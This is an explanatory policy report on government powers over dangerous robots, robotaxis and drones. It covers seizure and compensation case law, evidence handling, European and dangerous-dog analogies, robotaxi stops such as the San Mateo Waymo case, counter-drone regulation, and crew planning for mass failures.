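In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry had gone bad and demanded that a warehouse hand them over for destruction. The company argued that the city could wait for a court to decide, since nobody would eat the poultry while it was in cold storage. The Supreme Court ruled that the city did not have to wait, because bad food in storage might still reach customers. The owner could sue afterwards, and if the poultry had been good, the officials who destroyed it would have to pay.

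The company's argument is stronger for robots than for chicken. A robot in a police store with its battery removed can't hurt anyone, keeps most of its value and is important evidence. A later lawsuit also protects owners less than it did in 1908, because officials now have qualified immunity, which shields them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Officials can therefore reasonably seize a dangerous robot before a hearing, but they should not destroy it before then unless that is the only way to stop it.

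*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a law that lets federal inspectors stop a surface mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger or threatens significant environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this power because the law set fairly specific criteria and let mine operators ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The operators pointed out that inspectors had made mistakes. The Court answered that any system of regulation produces some errors, and that the test was whether the procedure could deal with them fairly.

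No single deadline applies to the hearing after a seizure. In *Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the Court accepted a 27-day wait for a hearing about a $134.50 towing charge. The driver had already paid and recovered his car, so he had lost only the use of the money. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), two women had waited more than a year to get back their cars, which police had seized from other people. The Court held that owners are entitled to a timely hearing on whether the state can keep their property, but not to a separate early hearing on who should have it in the meantime.

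These rulings set a constitutional minimum, which would be too little protection for someone who needs a robot to get out of bed. A law on robot seizures should require officers to leave a written receipt explaining the seizure and give the owner a hearing within about five days. If the owner depends on the robot, the manufacturer or the authorities should also have to provide a replacement or a human carer.

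### Who pays for the damage?

Officers stopping a robot may break a door, wreck the machine and damage a neighbour's property. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". But federal appeals courts have repeatedly denied compensation to innocent people whose property police destroyed while pursuing someone else.

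The broadest rule comes from *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), in which an appeals court held that police action isn't a taking, because police aren't using eminent domain, the government's power to acquire property for projects such as roads. Police in Colorado had wrecked Leo Lech's house during a 19-hour standoff with an armed shoplifting suspect who had broken in.

Police similarly damaged Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, in 2020, after an armed fugitive hid there with a 15-year-old girl. Once he had let the girl go, they used tear gas and explosives to get in. A jury put Baker's losses at just under $60,000. Higginson (2023), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, rejected the broad rule from *Lech* but still ruled against her. Under his narrower rule, the government owes nothing when officers had to destroy property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker had always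 accepted that the damage was necessary, so the court did not examine whether it was. Elrod and Oldham (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, dissented when the full court refused to rehear the case, calling the necessity exception "novel".

Carlos Pena lost his case too. In 2022 a fugitive threw him out of his Los Angeles print shop. After 13 hours, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into the shop, then found that the man had already escaped. Pena estimated his losses at more than $60,000. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (Bennett and Friedland, 2025), Judge Bennett, writing for the majority, held that the Takings Clause doesn't cover reasonable and necessary destruction in defence of public safety. Judge Friedland also rejected the claim, but relied on a long-standing legal privilege to use reasonable force in searches and arrests.

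The courts' reasons matter for robots because some of them work only when police are looking for a person.

| Case | What police did | Why the owner got nothing | Would the reason cover a robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lech* (2019) | Wrecked a house where a suspect was hiding | Police were not using eminent domain | Yes |
| *Baker* (2023) | Used tear gas and explosives on a house | The damage was necessary in an active emergency | Yes, while the robot threatened someone |
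| *Slaybaugh* (2024) | Fired about 35 tear gas canisters into the home of a murder suspect's parents | Police may use reasonable force to make a lawful arrest | Probably not, because nobody arrests a robot |
| *Hadley* (2025) | Searched a home for a fugitive who had never been there | Police were not using eminent domain | Yes |
| *Pena* (2025) | Fired tear gas into a print shop | The damage was reasonable and necessary for public safety | Yes, if officers had no safer way to stop it |

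The broad rule applies even when police target the wrong house. Police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly linked a fugitive to the internet connection at Amy Hadley's home, then fired 30 tear gas canisters into it, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). She claimed at least $16,000, but the appeals court ruled against her because of its earlier decisions, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Hadley v. City of South Bend, Indiana* (2025). Under that rule, an owner whose house was wrecked by mistake in a search for a dangerous robot would get no compensation through the Takings Clause.

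Lawyers disagree about which courts exempt police action altogether. Hadley's petition to the Supreme Court, *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2026), lists the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, among them. The majority opinion in Pena's case puts it among the courts that reject a blanket exemption.

The Supreme Court has declined to settle the matter. In a statement on *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Sotomayor (2024) distinguished destruction that is necessary from destruction that is inevitable. In an 1879 case, an owner received no compensation after firefighters destroyed a building to stop a fire from spreading, but that building would have been lost anyway, whereas Baker's house would have survived if police had left it alone. The Court refused to hear Pena's and Hadley's appeals on 19 October 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

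That day Sotomayor also expressed "serious concerns" about a ruling that lets Chicago keep or sell cars over unpaid parking tickets without paying the owners or reducing their debts. The city had sold one man's car as scrap for $273. A city that impounded robots under a similar scheme could do the same to an owner who was slow to pay the storage fees.

Owners sometimes have a stronger claim to compensation under state law. Baker's lawyer told Law & Crime that Baker still had a claim under the Texas Constitution, because the Texas Supreme Court treats intentional destruction by police as a taking. Hadley's case is also going to a state court, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for property rights. Home insurance often doesn't help, since policies generally exclude damage caused by the government.

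Unlike the door or the neighbour's property, the robot is the source of the danger. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, without paying for the value of the trees. The owner of a defective robot would have a better claim against its manufacturer than against the government.

The city should pay for everyone else's losses. Having to pay shouldn't make officers hesitate in an emergency, because they wouldn't be spending their own money. The sums are also manageable. McKinney offered Baker the full amount before her trial, and she refused only because the city wouldn't promise to treat later victims the same way. Manufacturers usually have more money than fugitives, so a city has a better chance of recovering what it paid when the emergency involves a robot.

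### Searching the robot's memory

Seizing a robot doesn't entitle investigators to search its stored data. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because phones contain so much private information. A humanoid that has recorded every room of a house may contain even more. A warrant should therefore name the data that investigators need, such as the video, force readings, commands and software version from the hour around the injury. The owner can consent to the search instead, but the recordings may also show visitors who have not consented.

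Cutting the robot's power erases any evidence in its working memory, but leaving the robot on may let it overwrite its logs or receive an update or a command to delete them. In *Riley*, the Court suggested that police could protect a phone from remote deletion by switching it off or putting it in a bag that blocks radio signals. Blocking signals to a humanoid would require a shielded crate or room.

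If nobody is in danger, officers should photograph the robot and its indicator lights, isolate it from networks and wait for a specialist before switching it off. If they have to cut the power to free someone, they should note the time. The specialist can then copy the storage and calculate a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Experts for the owner and the manufacturer should have a chance to attend before anyone dismantles the gripper, because no one can repeat the examination afterwards.

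Investigators shouldn't wait too long to ask for the warrant. In one case, the agent in charge spent two weeks on a training course, and 21 days passed before investigators sought a warrant for a seized hard drive. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that the delay was unreasonable.

Some of the data may be on the manufacturer's servers, which a warrant for the robot wouldn't cover. Investigators should ask the company on the first day to preserve its records, then get a separate order for them. If the robot's storage is encrypted, they may need the company's help to read it. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but it dropped the case when someone else found a way in, so no appeals court ruled on whether Apple had to help.

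The robot may also contain its manufacturer's most valuable trade secrets, including the AI model that controls it. Investigators can still get a warrant for it, but they have to be careful with what they find. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. A court can limit access to named experts and keep the model out of the public record while still letting investigators publish the cause of the injury. Letting the manufacturer do the only examination would be a mistake, given that Cruise's reports in 2023 left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

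### Property rights in Europe

Police in England and Wales can enter property without a warrant to save "life or limb" or to prevent serious damage to property, so they could enter to stop a robot that was wrecking a kitchen even if nobody was in danger. If they seize the robot, its owner can rely on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions in most European countries.

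Any interference with property must have a basis in law, serve the public interest and strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. When the state deprives someone of property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. When it only controls how someone uses property, compensation is one factor in the balance. Holding a dangerous robot would usually count as control. Destroying it might also count as control, so the owner couldn't be sure of being paid.

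In *Air Canada v. United Kingdom* (1995), customs officers seized an airliner worth more than £60 million after finding cannabis in its cargo. They returned it the same day after the airline paid £50,000. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by five votes to four. The case suggests that officials can seize even a very expensive machine from an owner who hasn't committed a crime, and can attach conditions to its return.

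Keeping a seized machine without good reason can be unlawful. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), police held a man's computer server for more than seven months without examining it, and the court found a violation. Investigators who need only a robot's data should therefore copy the data and return the robot, if it is safe.

German police laws handle compensation more sensibly than the American cases. Under them, the state generally compensates uninvolved people for damage from lawful police action, but not people responsible for the danger, who can include the owner of a dangerous object. If police broke a neighbour's fence while stopping a robot, the state would pay the neighbour, but the robot's owner would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer for damage to the robot.

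### Dangerous dogs as a model

Dogs, like AI-controlled machines, are private property that can move by itself and hurt people, and courts already have powers to deal with them. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, police in England and Wales can seize a dog that appears dangerously out of control. A magistrates' court may order its destruction even without a prosecution. Destruction is mandatory only for banned types, and the court can spare even those if satisfied that the dog wouldn't endanger the public. To judge the danger, the court considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner is a fit and proper person to have it.

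After a conviction for letting a dog get dangerously out of control, a court can let the dog live on conditions, such as wearing a muzzle and staying on a lead in public. If the owner breaks them, the dog can be put down. An owner can appeal against a destruction order, and the dog stays alive until the appeal is decided.

Most of the procedure for dangerous dogs would also work for a robot that had injured someone. An engineer could assess it in place of a dog behaviourist, and the court could return the robot with limits on its speed and grip or a ban on using it near children. A fit owner would be one who installs safety updates and hasn't tampered with the controls. Storing a robot is also cheaper and kinder than keeping a dog in kennels for months, so there would be less pressure to destroy it before everyone involved had examined it.

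### One defect in thousands of machines

The comparison with dogs fails when several robots share a fault. A dog that bites may have been badly trained or mistreated, and other dogs of its breed may be safe, but a robot that crushes someone's arm may be running the same software as every other robot of its model.

Suppose 20,000 robots share a fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 days of use by a robot:

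20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 injuries a day

If a court destroys the robot that caused the first injury, the expected number of injuries falls only to 1.9999 a day, because almost all of the danger comes from robots in other people's homes. The court might also destroy the best evidence of the cause.

Separate hearings for all 20,000 robots would make little sense. They would take years, and one magistrate might return a robot while another ordered an identical one destroyed. The owners also couldn't explain the software at a hearing; only the manufacturer can.

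British law bans whole types of dog, including pit bull terriers and, since 2024, XL Bullies, unless the owner has an exemption, which comes with conditions such as neutering and muzzling. The government offered £200 to owners who chose to have an XL Bully put down. Critics argue that breed is a poor guide to how an individual dog will behave. Robots that share software are much more predictable from their type, although wear, settings and surroundings also affect their behaviour.

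It would make sense for a local court to decide who keeps the robot that caused the injury, and for a regulator with power over every robot of that model to decide whether the others can stay in use. Police should have to report each seizure to the regulator within a day, including the model and software version, because two similar injuries in different towns may be the first sign of a shared fault.

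A court's decision about a robot can also go out of date, because a single software update can make the robot safer or more dangerous overnight, while a dog's temperament rarely changes that fast. A court that returns a robot should therefore record which software version the engineer tested. If a later update changes how the robot moves or grips, the manufacturer should have to show that the court's limits still work before the owner switches the robot back on.

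## What do these powers do to privacy, movement and protest?

When an official stops a robotaxi, its passengers are stopped too, but the property rules that protect a robot's owner do little for them because they don't own the car. The car's cameras and trip records can also show police where they went and what they did on the way. An order that keeps robotaxis out of a few streets can make it harder to reach a protest there.

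### Stopping the people inside

Police in California pulled over a car to check whether its registration had expired. An officer recognised the passenger, Bruce Brendlin, as a parole violator, arrested him and found methamphetamine on him, according to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*. The state later conceded that police had no good reason to stop the car. The courts still had to decide whether Brendlin could challenge the stop, since he hadn't been driving.

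California's highest court ruled that a passenger couldn't challenge a traffic stop. It held that the stop detains only the driver and that halting the passengers is a necessary byproduct, according to the Federalist Society's *Brendlin v. California*. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Brendlin v. California* (2007). It held that police also seize the passenger when they stop a car, so the passenger can challenge the stop under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Souter reasoned that "any reasonable passenger would have understood the police officers to be exercising control", according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Supreme Court*.

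This ruling matters more in a robotaxi because there is no driver to object. The company could complain, but it wants to keep operating in the city and has little reason to argue with the police over one trip.

A stop can be lawful even if nobody aboard has done anything wrong. If a robotaxi's brakes are failing, police can reasonably halt it to protect the passengers. That reason no longer applies once the passengers are safe. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that officers can't prolong a traffic stop to have a dog sniff the car for drugs unless they have grounds for suspicion. By the same logic, officers who stop a robotaxi because of a fault shouldn't keep its passengers there to question them about something else.

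In her 2019 essay *Automated Seizures*, Elizabeth Joh considers what happens to these rules when police can stop cars remotely and automatically. Traffic stops are the most common contact most American adults have with the police, and today they involve making a driver pull over. Joh notes that some people already saw automated stops as a desirable policing tool.

Stopping a car remotely takes police much less effort than pulling it over. An officer who has to follow a car and walk up to its window can stop only a few in an hour, whereas one message could halt every robotaxi in a neighbourhood because a suspect might be in one of them. Existing law offers some protection against such mass stops. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks set up to look for drugs, although it indicated that police could use one to catch a dangerous criminal likely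 to flee by a particular route.

Driverless cars could also reduce the number of police stops. Woods (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation*, expects officers to have less need to stop drunk drivers or investigate hit-and-runs. The benefit may be uneven, however. In a Motherboard interview quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, Joh said that richer people would get self-driving cars first while poorer drivers continued to face ordinary stops. Robotaxis weaken that prediction a little because people can ride in them without buying one.

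### The San Mateo stop

On 6 July 2026 a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, California, about two passengers. On the car's internal camera they appeared to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window, according to KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026). They turned out to be 15-year-olds with a toy that shoots soft water beads. The car pulled into a shopping centre car park, where about half a dozen officers ordered them out.

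Who decided to stop the car matters legally because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026), reports that Waymo pulled the car over and told officers it was doing so. ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the police stopped it, but also quotes the police department's post, which begins "After calling us and stopping the car". That phrase seems to describe what Waymo did, so the first account is probably right.

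If Waymo acted on its own initiative, the seizure under the Fourth Amendment began only when officers took control in the car park. If the police had asked for the stop, Waymo would have been acting as their agent, and the Fourth Amendment would have applied from when the car turned off its route. The police probably had sufficient grounds in either case, because apparent gunfire from a moving car is good reason to stop it, even if the gun turns out to be a toy.

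Police said Waymo's operator told the teenage passengers that the car was having issues and was disabled, KTVU reports. A police spokesperson said the teenagers "were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle", but that is less reassuring if they stayed because they believed the car had broken down.

Misleading them was defensible here, since someone with a real gun might have used it if they heard that police were coming. It would be a bad habit for lesser misconduct, because a passenger who suspects that "the car has a fault" may mean "the police are on their way" could ignore the message when the battery really is overheating.

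Waymo did not answer the Associated Press's questions about how it learned of the teenagers' behaviour or whether it told them the car was pulling over. A bystander had photographed them hanging out of the windows, so someone on the street may have complained first. According to Waymo's support page, staff may review video after someone reports a problem, and in urgent cases may occasionally watch live video during a trip. The company also says it does not use facial recognition to identify people.

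The police department joked about the case on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" (Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, 2026). Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, said that being alone in a car "makes you think it's private" (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Waymo Called the Cops on Teen Riders, Raising Privacy Concerns*).

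A taxi driver would probably have called the police too, but passengers can see a driver and behave accordingly. In a robotaxi, they don't know whether anyone is watching.

### Footage and trip records

Police can also use a robotaxi company's records when nothing has gone wrong with the car. In San Francisco, a burglar stole activewear from a yoga studio and left in a Waymo. Police filed a warrant months later, but the company no longer had the interior footage and had blurred the faces in the exterior footage for privacy, according to CyberGuy's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*.

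Deleting footage early may have helped that thief, but it also protected the car's other passengers, most of whom were not suspected of anything. An early request to preserve the recording of that one trip would have given the police their evidence without affecting anyone else.

Waymo told CyberGuy that it checks whether each police request has a valid legal basis. The company can still volunteer information, as it did in San Mateo. The main precedent on police demands for location records is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether they need one for a shorter period, so it's unclear whether they need one for the record of a single robotaxi trip. A daily rider's record is much more like the one in *Carpenter*.

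Household humanoids and delivery robots carry cameras too. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari warn in *Regulating Police Robots* that mobile robots with cameras and analytics will speed up the spread of police surveillance. They are writing about robots that the police operate, but a department with access to the cameras on companies' robots would get much the same coverage without buying any. A law that lets officials stop a robot should therefore state that this power doesn't include access to the robot's cameras, except as needed to stop it safely.

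### Keeping vehicles away from a protest

A planned march wouldn't by itself justify a California geofencing directive, but a fight or a fire during the march might. The official who sent the directive could then close a larger area, or close it for longer, than the danger required.

In August 2014, during protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over a police officer's killing of Michael Brown, the FAA restricted flights over about 37 square miles at the request of local police. The stated reason was safety, after reports of shots at a police helicopter. The Associated Press later obtained recordings showing that local authorities had privately admitted the purpose was to keep news helicopters away.

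Companies also have their own good reasons to withdraw their cars. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended service in that part of the city. Some protesters may prefer the cars to stay away, because they film the street around them.

Under the First Amendment, officials can restrict the time, place and manner of a protest if the restriction doesn't depend on what the protesters are saying, is narrowly tailored and leaves them other good ways to be heard. A one-hour robotaxi ban on three streets while firefighters work would almost certainly pass this test, since people could still walk or take a bus. A day-long ban across half the city would be much harder to defend, especially if other traffic could still get through.

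Walking the last few streets isn't possible for everyone. Suppose an exclusion zone extends 300 metres from its centre. Someone with a walking frame who moves at half a metre per second would need:

300 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

Robotaxis are especially useful to blind passengers, because human drivers sometimes illegally refuse to carry guide dogs. But if the car lets them out in an unfamiliar car park, they may not know where the entrance is or which way the traffic moves. A wheelchair user who needs a ramp doesn't have "every ability to exit" just because the door is unlocked. The operator should have to tell passengers where the car is going and why, choose a stopping place they can use, and send help if they can't continue alone. Where the danger allows, a fixed pick-up point at the edge of the zone would also help people leave a protest that has turned violent.

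### The law on disabling drones

Congress has gone further with drones, passing a statute that lets officials disable them in flight. Officials needed the statute because ordinary American law forbids most ways of doing this. A drone is legally an aircraft, so destroying or seizing one can violate laws that protect aircraft. Jamming its signals can break laws that protect communications and satellites, and taking over its controls may count as computer hacking. Even intercepting the signals to find the pilot can violate wiretapping law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). These laws protect bystanders, since a jammer aimed at a drone may also cut off an emergency call.

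In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from some of these laws so that they could protect certain facilities and events from drones. Local police, who were not exempt, needed federal officers on hand, and only the Super Bowl, the World Series and the World Cup final qualified for this protection, according to The Droning Company's *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law*.

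The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, extended counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies (Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026)). According to the Congressional Research Service, it also lets federal agencies use these powers when necessary to "enforce the law" or "protect the public", not only to protect a listed facility.

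The details for state and local agencies are in a July 2026 regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *6 CFR Part 124*. An operation normally goes like this:

1. The person who will disable the drone completes an FBI course, which lasts two weeks for most officers, and holds a drone pilot's certificate.
2. A senior official signs a plan that a lawyer has reviewed. It can last up to 30 days, or 365 days at a fixed site such as a prison.
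3. The agency notifies federal agencies, usually 30 days ahead, and coordinates with the FAA. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it can act first and notify them within two hours.
4. The operator decides whether this particular drone poses a current risk, warns its pilot if there is time, and uses the least disruptive method that will work.
5. The agency tells the FAA within five minutes of activating the system and files a report within 48 hours of taking action.

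The regulation applies to drones that pose a risk, so a malfunctioning one can qualify even if nobody meant any harm. Ignoring a warning counts as a sign of danger, which could mislead an operator facing an autonomous drone, because there may be no pilot to receive the warning.

One of the best provisions stops a police chief from ordering an operator to disable a drone when the operator judges that it isn't a sufficient threat or that acting would do more harm. The agency can't punish the operator for refusing in good faith, but the chief can still tell them to hold back. The operator can see the crowd under the drone, which a commander across town may be unable to see.

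Police can intercept a drone's signals only as far as they need to deal with the threat. They must delete recordings of its control signals within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a criminal investigation. They must also keep a log of each use of the power for at least six years. They can't use the power solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. State and local agencies lose the power on 31 December 2031 unless Congress renews it.

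The regulation doesn't allow any of these measures against an aircraft with people on board, which would rule out using them on a pilotless air taxi carrying passengers. This restriction is also why Congress couldn't simply copy the drone law for robotaxis.

### Objections and replies

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, opposed the 2018 law. They objected that it let officials intercept a drone's signals and destroy the drone without a warrant, and that journalists use drones to film things the government would prefer to hide. The earlier text of the U.S. Code's *§ 124n. Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* also left officials to define the "credible threat" that would justify acting.

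The 2026 regulation defines a credible threat and requires officers to disregard activity that the First Amendment protects. It also bars them from using the power "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising those rights. But the word "solely" means an officer could still use the power for that purpose if safety were also a motive.

The regulation also lists flying in FAA-restricted airspace as a possible sign of a threat. If a restriction were again used to keep journalists away, as in Ferguson, it could help to justify disabling a journalist's drone. The operator disabling it would still have to find that the drone itself posed a current risk, which should protect a small drone hovering away from the crowd.

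Finding a drone's pilot means locating a person, who may be a protester. The regulation's 180-day rule limits how long police can keep that location if they got it by intercepting signals under the statute. The rule doesn't cover information they could have obtained without relying on the statute. That may include much of what drones have to broadcast, so a department could build a record of who flies at protests without breaking the rule.

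Event organisers and state governments reply that the danger is growing and that federal officers can't be everywhere. Roger Goodell, commissioner of the National Football League, argued that local police need "the tools to prevent harm" as more drones fly in restricted airspace. More than 30 governors had urged Congress to act, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*.

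Requiring a warrant for each drone would be unworkable, because a drone can cross a stadium car park before an officer could finish applying for one. But the need for speed doesn't justify telling the public so little afterwards. The regulation requires agencies to protect operationally sensitive information from public records requests as far as the law allows. Their reports go to federal agencies, which use them to inform Congress, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the totals.

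The penalties are also uneven. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 per violation. If an agency keeps recordings of protesters for too long, the regulation provides for audits and possible suspension but no fine.

Most drones that police detect will be harmless. The FAA had more than a million on its register in December 2024, and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Suppose that one flight in 1,000 near big events is dangerous, and that operators catch all of these but also mistake 1% of the harmless ones for threats. In 10,000 flights, they would disable:

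- 10 dangerous drones
- 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless drones

About nine in ten of the drones authorities brought down would have been harmless, even with a low error rate. The real rates are unknown, which is a good reason to publish the results.

For now, a shortage of trained officers limits both the benefits of these powers and the mistakes made in using them. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's centre in Alabama had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that 29 governors asked in October for more training places and for regional courses. Business groups want more training sites too. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, also asks the government to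 confirm that wiretapping laws don't stop companies from using passive radio sensors to detect drones near their sites.

Mobile phone companies are more worried about interference. Their trade group, CTIA, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reconsider four decisions on counter-drone equipment, arguing that one departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026)).

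### Safeguards against misuse

The table sets seven safeguards against the drone regulation and suggests how each could work for robotaxis.

| Safeguard | In the drone regulation | For robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| A defined danger | A current risk from the particular drone | Police could request a stop over an apparent gun, but not over underage drinking alone |
| A named official | A senior official signs the plan, and a certified operator makes the final decision | The officer gives a name, and a senior official approves any large exclusion zone |
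| A time limit | 30 days, or 365 at a fixed site | A zone lapses after a few hours unless someone renews it |
| A log | Kept for at least six years | Records who asked for what, and when |
| Notice | General public notice, and a warning to the pilot if time allows | Passengers learn at once that police requested the stop, or soon afterwards if telling them would be dangerous |
| Independent review | Audits by federal agencies | A judge or outside body examines a sample of orders and any complaints |
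| Public counts | Not required | The state publishes the number of stops, zones and footage requests |

Requiring a defined danger and a named official might not have helped in Ferguson, because the police had a plausible safety reason to put on the form. A short time limit would have made them justify the restriction again each day. Journalists exposed the real purpose by obtaining recordings. Logs are most useful when someone outside the police can see them, and the drone regulation is weakest on giving outsiders that access.

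An attacker would learn almost nothing about tactics from totals published three months late. The drone regulation already requires agencies to report how many drones they detected, warned and disabled, so publishing the totals would take little extra work. Logs can also threaten privacy, so a log of robotaxi stops should record the order and the car but not the passengers' names or other trips.

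Officers should not need a judge's approval before every stop, because they may have only minutes to act, as they did in San Mateo when responding to what looked like a shooting. Brief stops are better reviewed afterwards, but an exclusion zone that lasts more than a day leaves enough time to ask a judge.

None of these safeguards would bind a company that decides on its own to stop a car and call the police. California could use its permits to require companies to publish when staff may watch live video, what behaviour leads them to call the police and how often they do so. Companies should also use fault messages only for real faults, except when telling the truth would put someone in danger.

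## What people, equipment and organisation would a response body need?

A city that has to deal with a failed machine needs someone to answer the phone, a crew that can reach the machine and a safe place to put it. If nobody knows why it failed, the city also needs engineers and a laboratory. Most of this already exists for robotaxis, but much less exists for humanoid robots. The resources for robotaxis are split between organisations that don't always share information.

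### What each task requires

| Task | What it takes | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the operator | A phone line with enough staff for a mass failure | Company hotlines, which in California must answer within 30 seconds |
| Make one machine safe | Police officers and firefighters who know its controls | Company training for robotaxis, and little for humanoids |
| Clear many machines | Drivers, tow trucks and flatbeds | Operators' roadside crews and private towing firms |
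| Deal with a battery fire | Thermal cameras, a large water supply and open space for the wreck | Fire crews with experience of ordinary electric cars |
| Work out what is wrong | Engineers on call day and night | Mostly the manufacturer's own staff |
| Keep the evidence | A locked store that blocks radio signals | Police stores, designed mainly for smaller items |
| Find the cause | A laboratory that can reproduce the fault | Manufacturers' laboratories and parts of several government ones |

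The cheapest improvement is a better contact point. In Issues in Science and Technology, Moe and Andrews advise cities to name one contact for robot incidents, keep a public register of authorised robots and set up a standing channel with the emergency services for fleet failures. These steps need no new state or federal powers. With a register, an officer who finds a delivery robot on its side could quickly look up who runs it.

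The American chemical industry has funded a 24-hour call centre called CHEMTREC since 1971. Fire crews at a leaking tanker can ring it to find out what the chemical is and how to handle it. Robot makers could pay for a similar service with a single number covering all makes, so dispatchers wouldn't have to look for the right company's hotline.

Seized machines are hard to store. A burning car battery can take thousands of gallons of water to cool, while a typical American fire engine carries 500 to 1,000, and the battery can catch fire again days later. Fire crews therefore want the wreck outdoors, away from anything that could burn, but investigators want it locked indoors and out of radio contact. A reasonable compromise is to keep it in a guarded yard until a specialist has removed the battery, then move the rest into a shielded room.

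To reproduce a fault, a laboratory needs an identical machine, the exact software version and often a connection to the manufacturer's servers. Perlo and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate embodied AI. They suggest creating a national testing laboratory within a government AI safety institute, or giving the job to private companies.

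The United States has some of what a laboratory for testing faulty machines would need. NHTSA tests vehicles in Ohio, the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops test methods for robots, and the NTSB reads data recorders from crashed aircraft. Manufacturers could help by giving the laboratory one working machine of each model and a copy of every software release. Otherwise, a manufacturer may have updated every machine with a fault before investigators can test one.

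### How many crews does a mass failure need?

Suppose that 100 cars stall and each takes one crew 15 minutes, including travel:

100 × 15 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 crew-hours

Twenty-five crews, each clearing four cars, could finish in an hour. The table shows how the answer changes with the time per car.

| Time per car | Possible situation | Crews needed to finish in one hour | Time with 25 crews |
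|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Officers are already nearby and can drive the cars | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Roads are clear | 25 | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | Traffic is heavy | 50 | 2 hours |
| 45 minutes | Some roads are blocked | 100 | 3 hours |
| 2 hours | Tow trucks can't get through | Impossible | 8 hours |

If each car takes 45 minutes instead of 15, a crew can finish only one car within the hour instead of four, so four times as many crews are needed. Adding crews may not help, since every tow truck adds to the jam. Crews on motorcycles could get through more easily and, if a car still had charge, drive it to the kerb. For a planned event like the fireworks on 4 July, the operator could station crews inside the area before the traffic builds up.

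The order in which crews clear the cars also matters. If ten of the 100 cars are blocking ambulance routes, 25 crews could clear them in the first 15 minutes, provided they know where those cars are. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on a Washington Post report, says that Waymo doesn't share a stuck car's exact location with the people it pays to rescue the car. Sharing the location would cost almost nothing and save the crews time.

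About 64 Waymo cars, roughly 8% of those in the affected area, got stuck during San Francisco's blackout. At 15 minutes per car, retrieving them would take 16 crew-hours. If the same share of a 4,000-car fleet got stuck in one city, retrieving the roughly 310 stuck cars would take 77 crew-hours, even on clear roads. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and service area.

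Preventing stalls would reduce the number of crews needed. Suppose that all 829 Waymo cars in the blackout area had asked for remote help at once and that each answer took a minute. Even if all of the roughly 70 remote agents Waymo had on duty worldwide had dropped everything else, the last car would have waited:

829 ÷ 70 ≈ 12 minutes

The cars might then have sent another request at the next dark traffic light. Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a NHTSA forum that the company had learned to identify when a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without waiting for a reply (Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026)).

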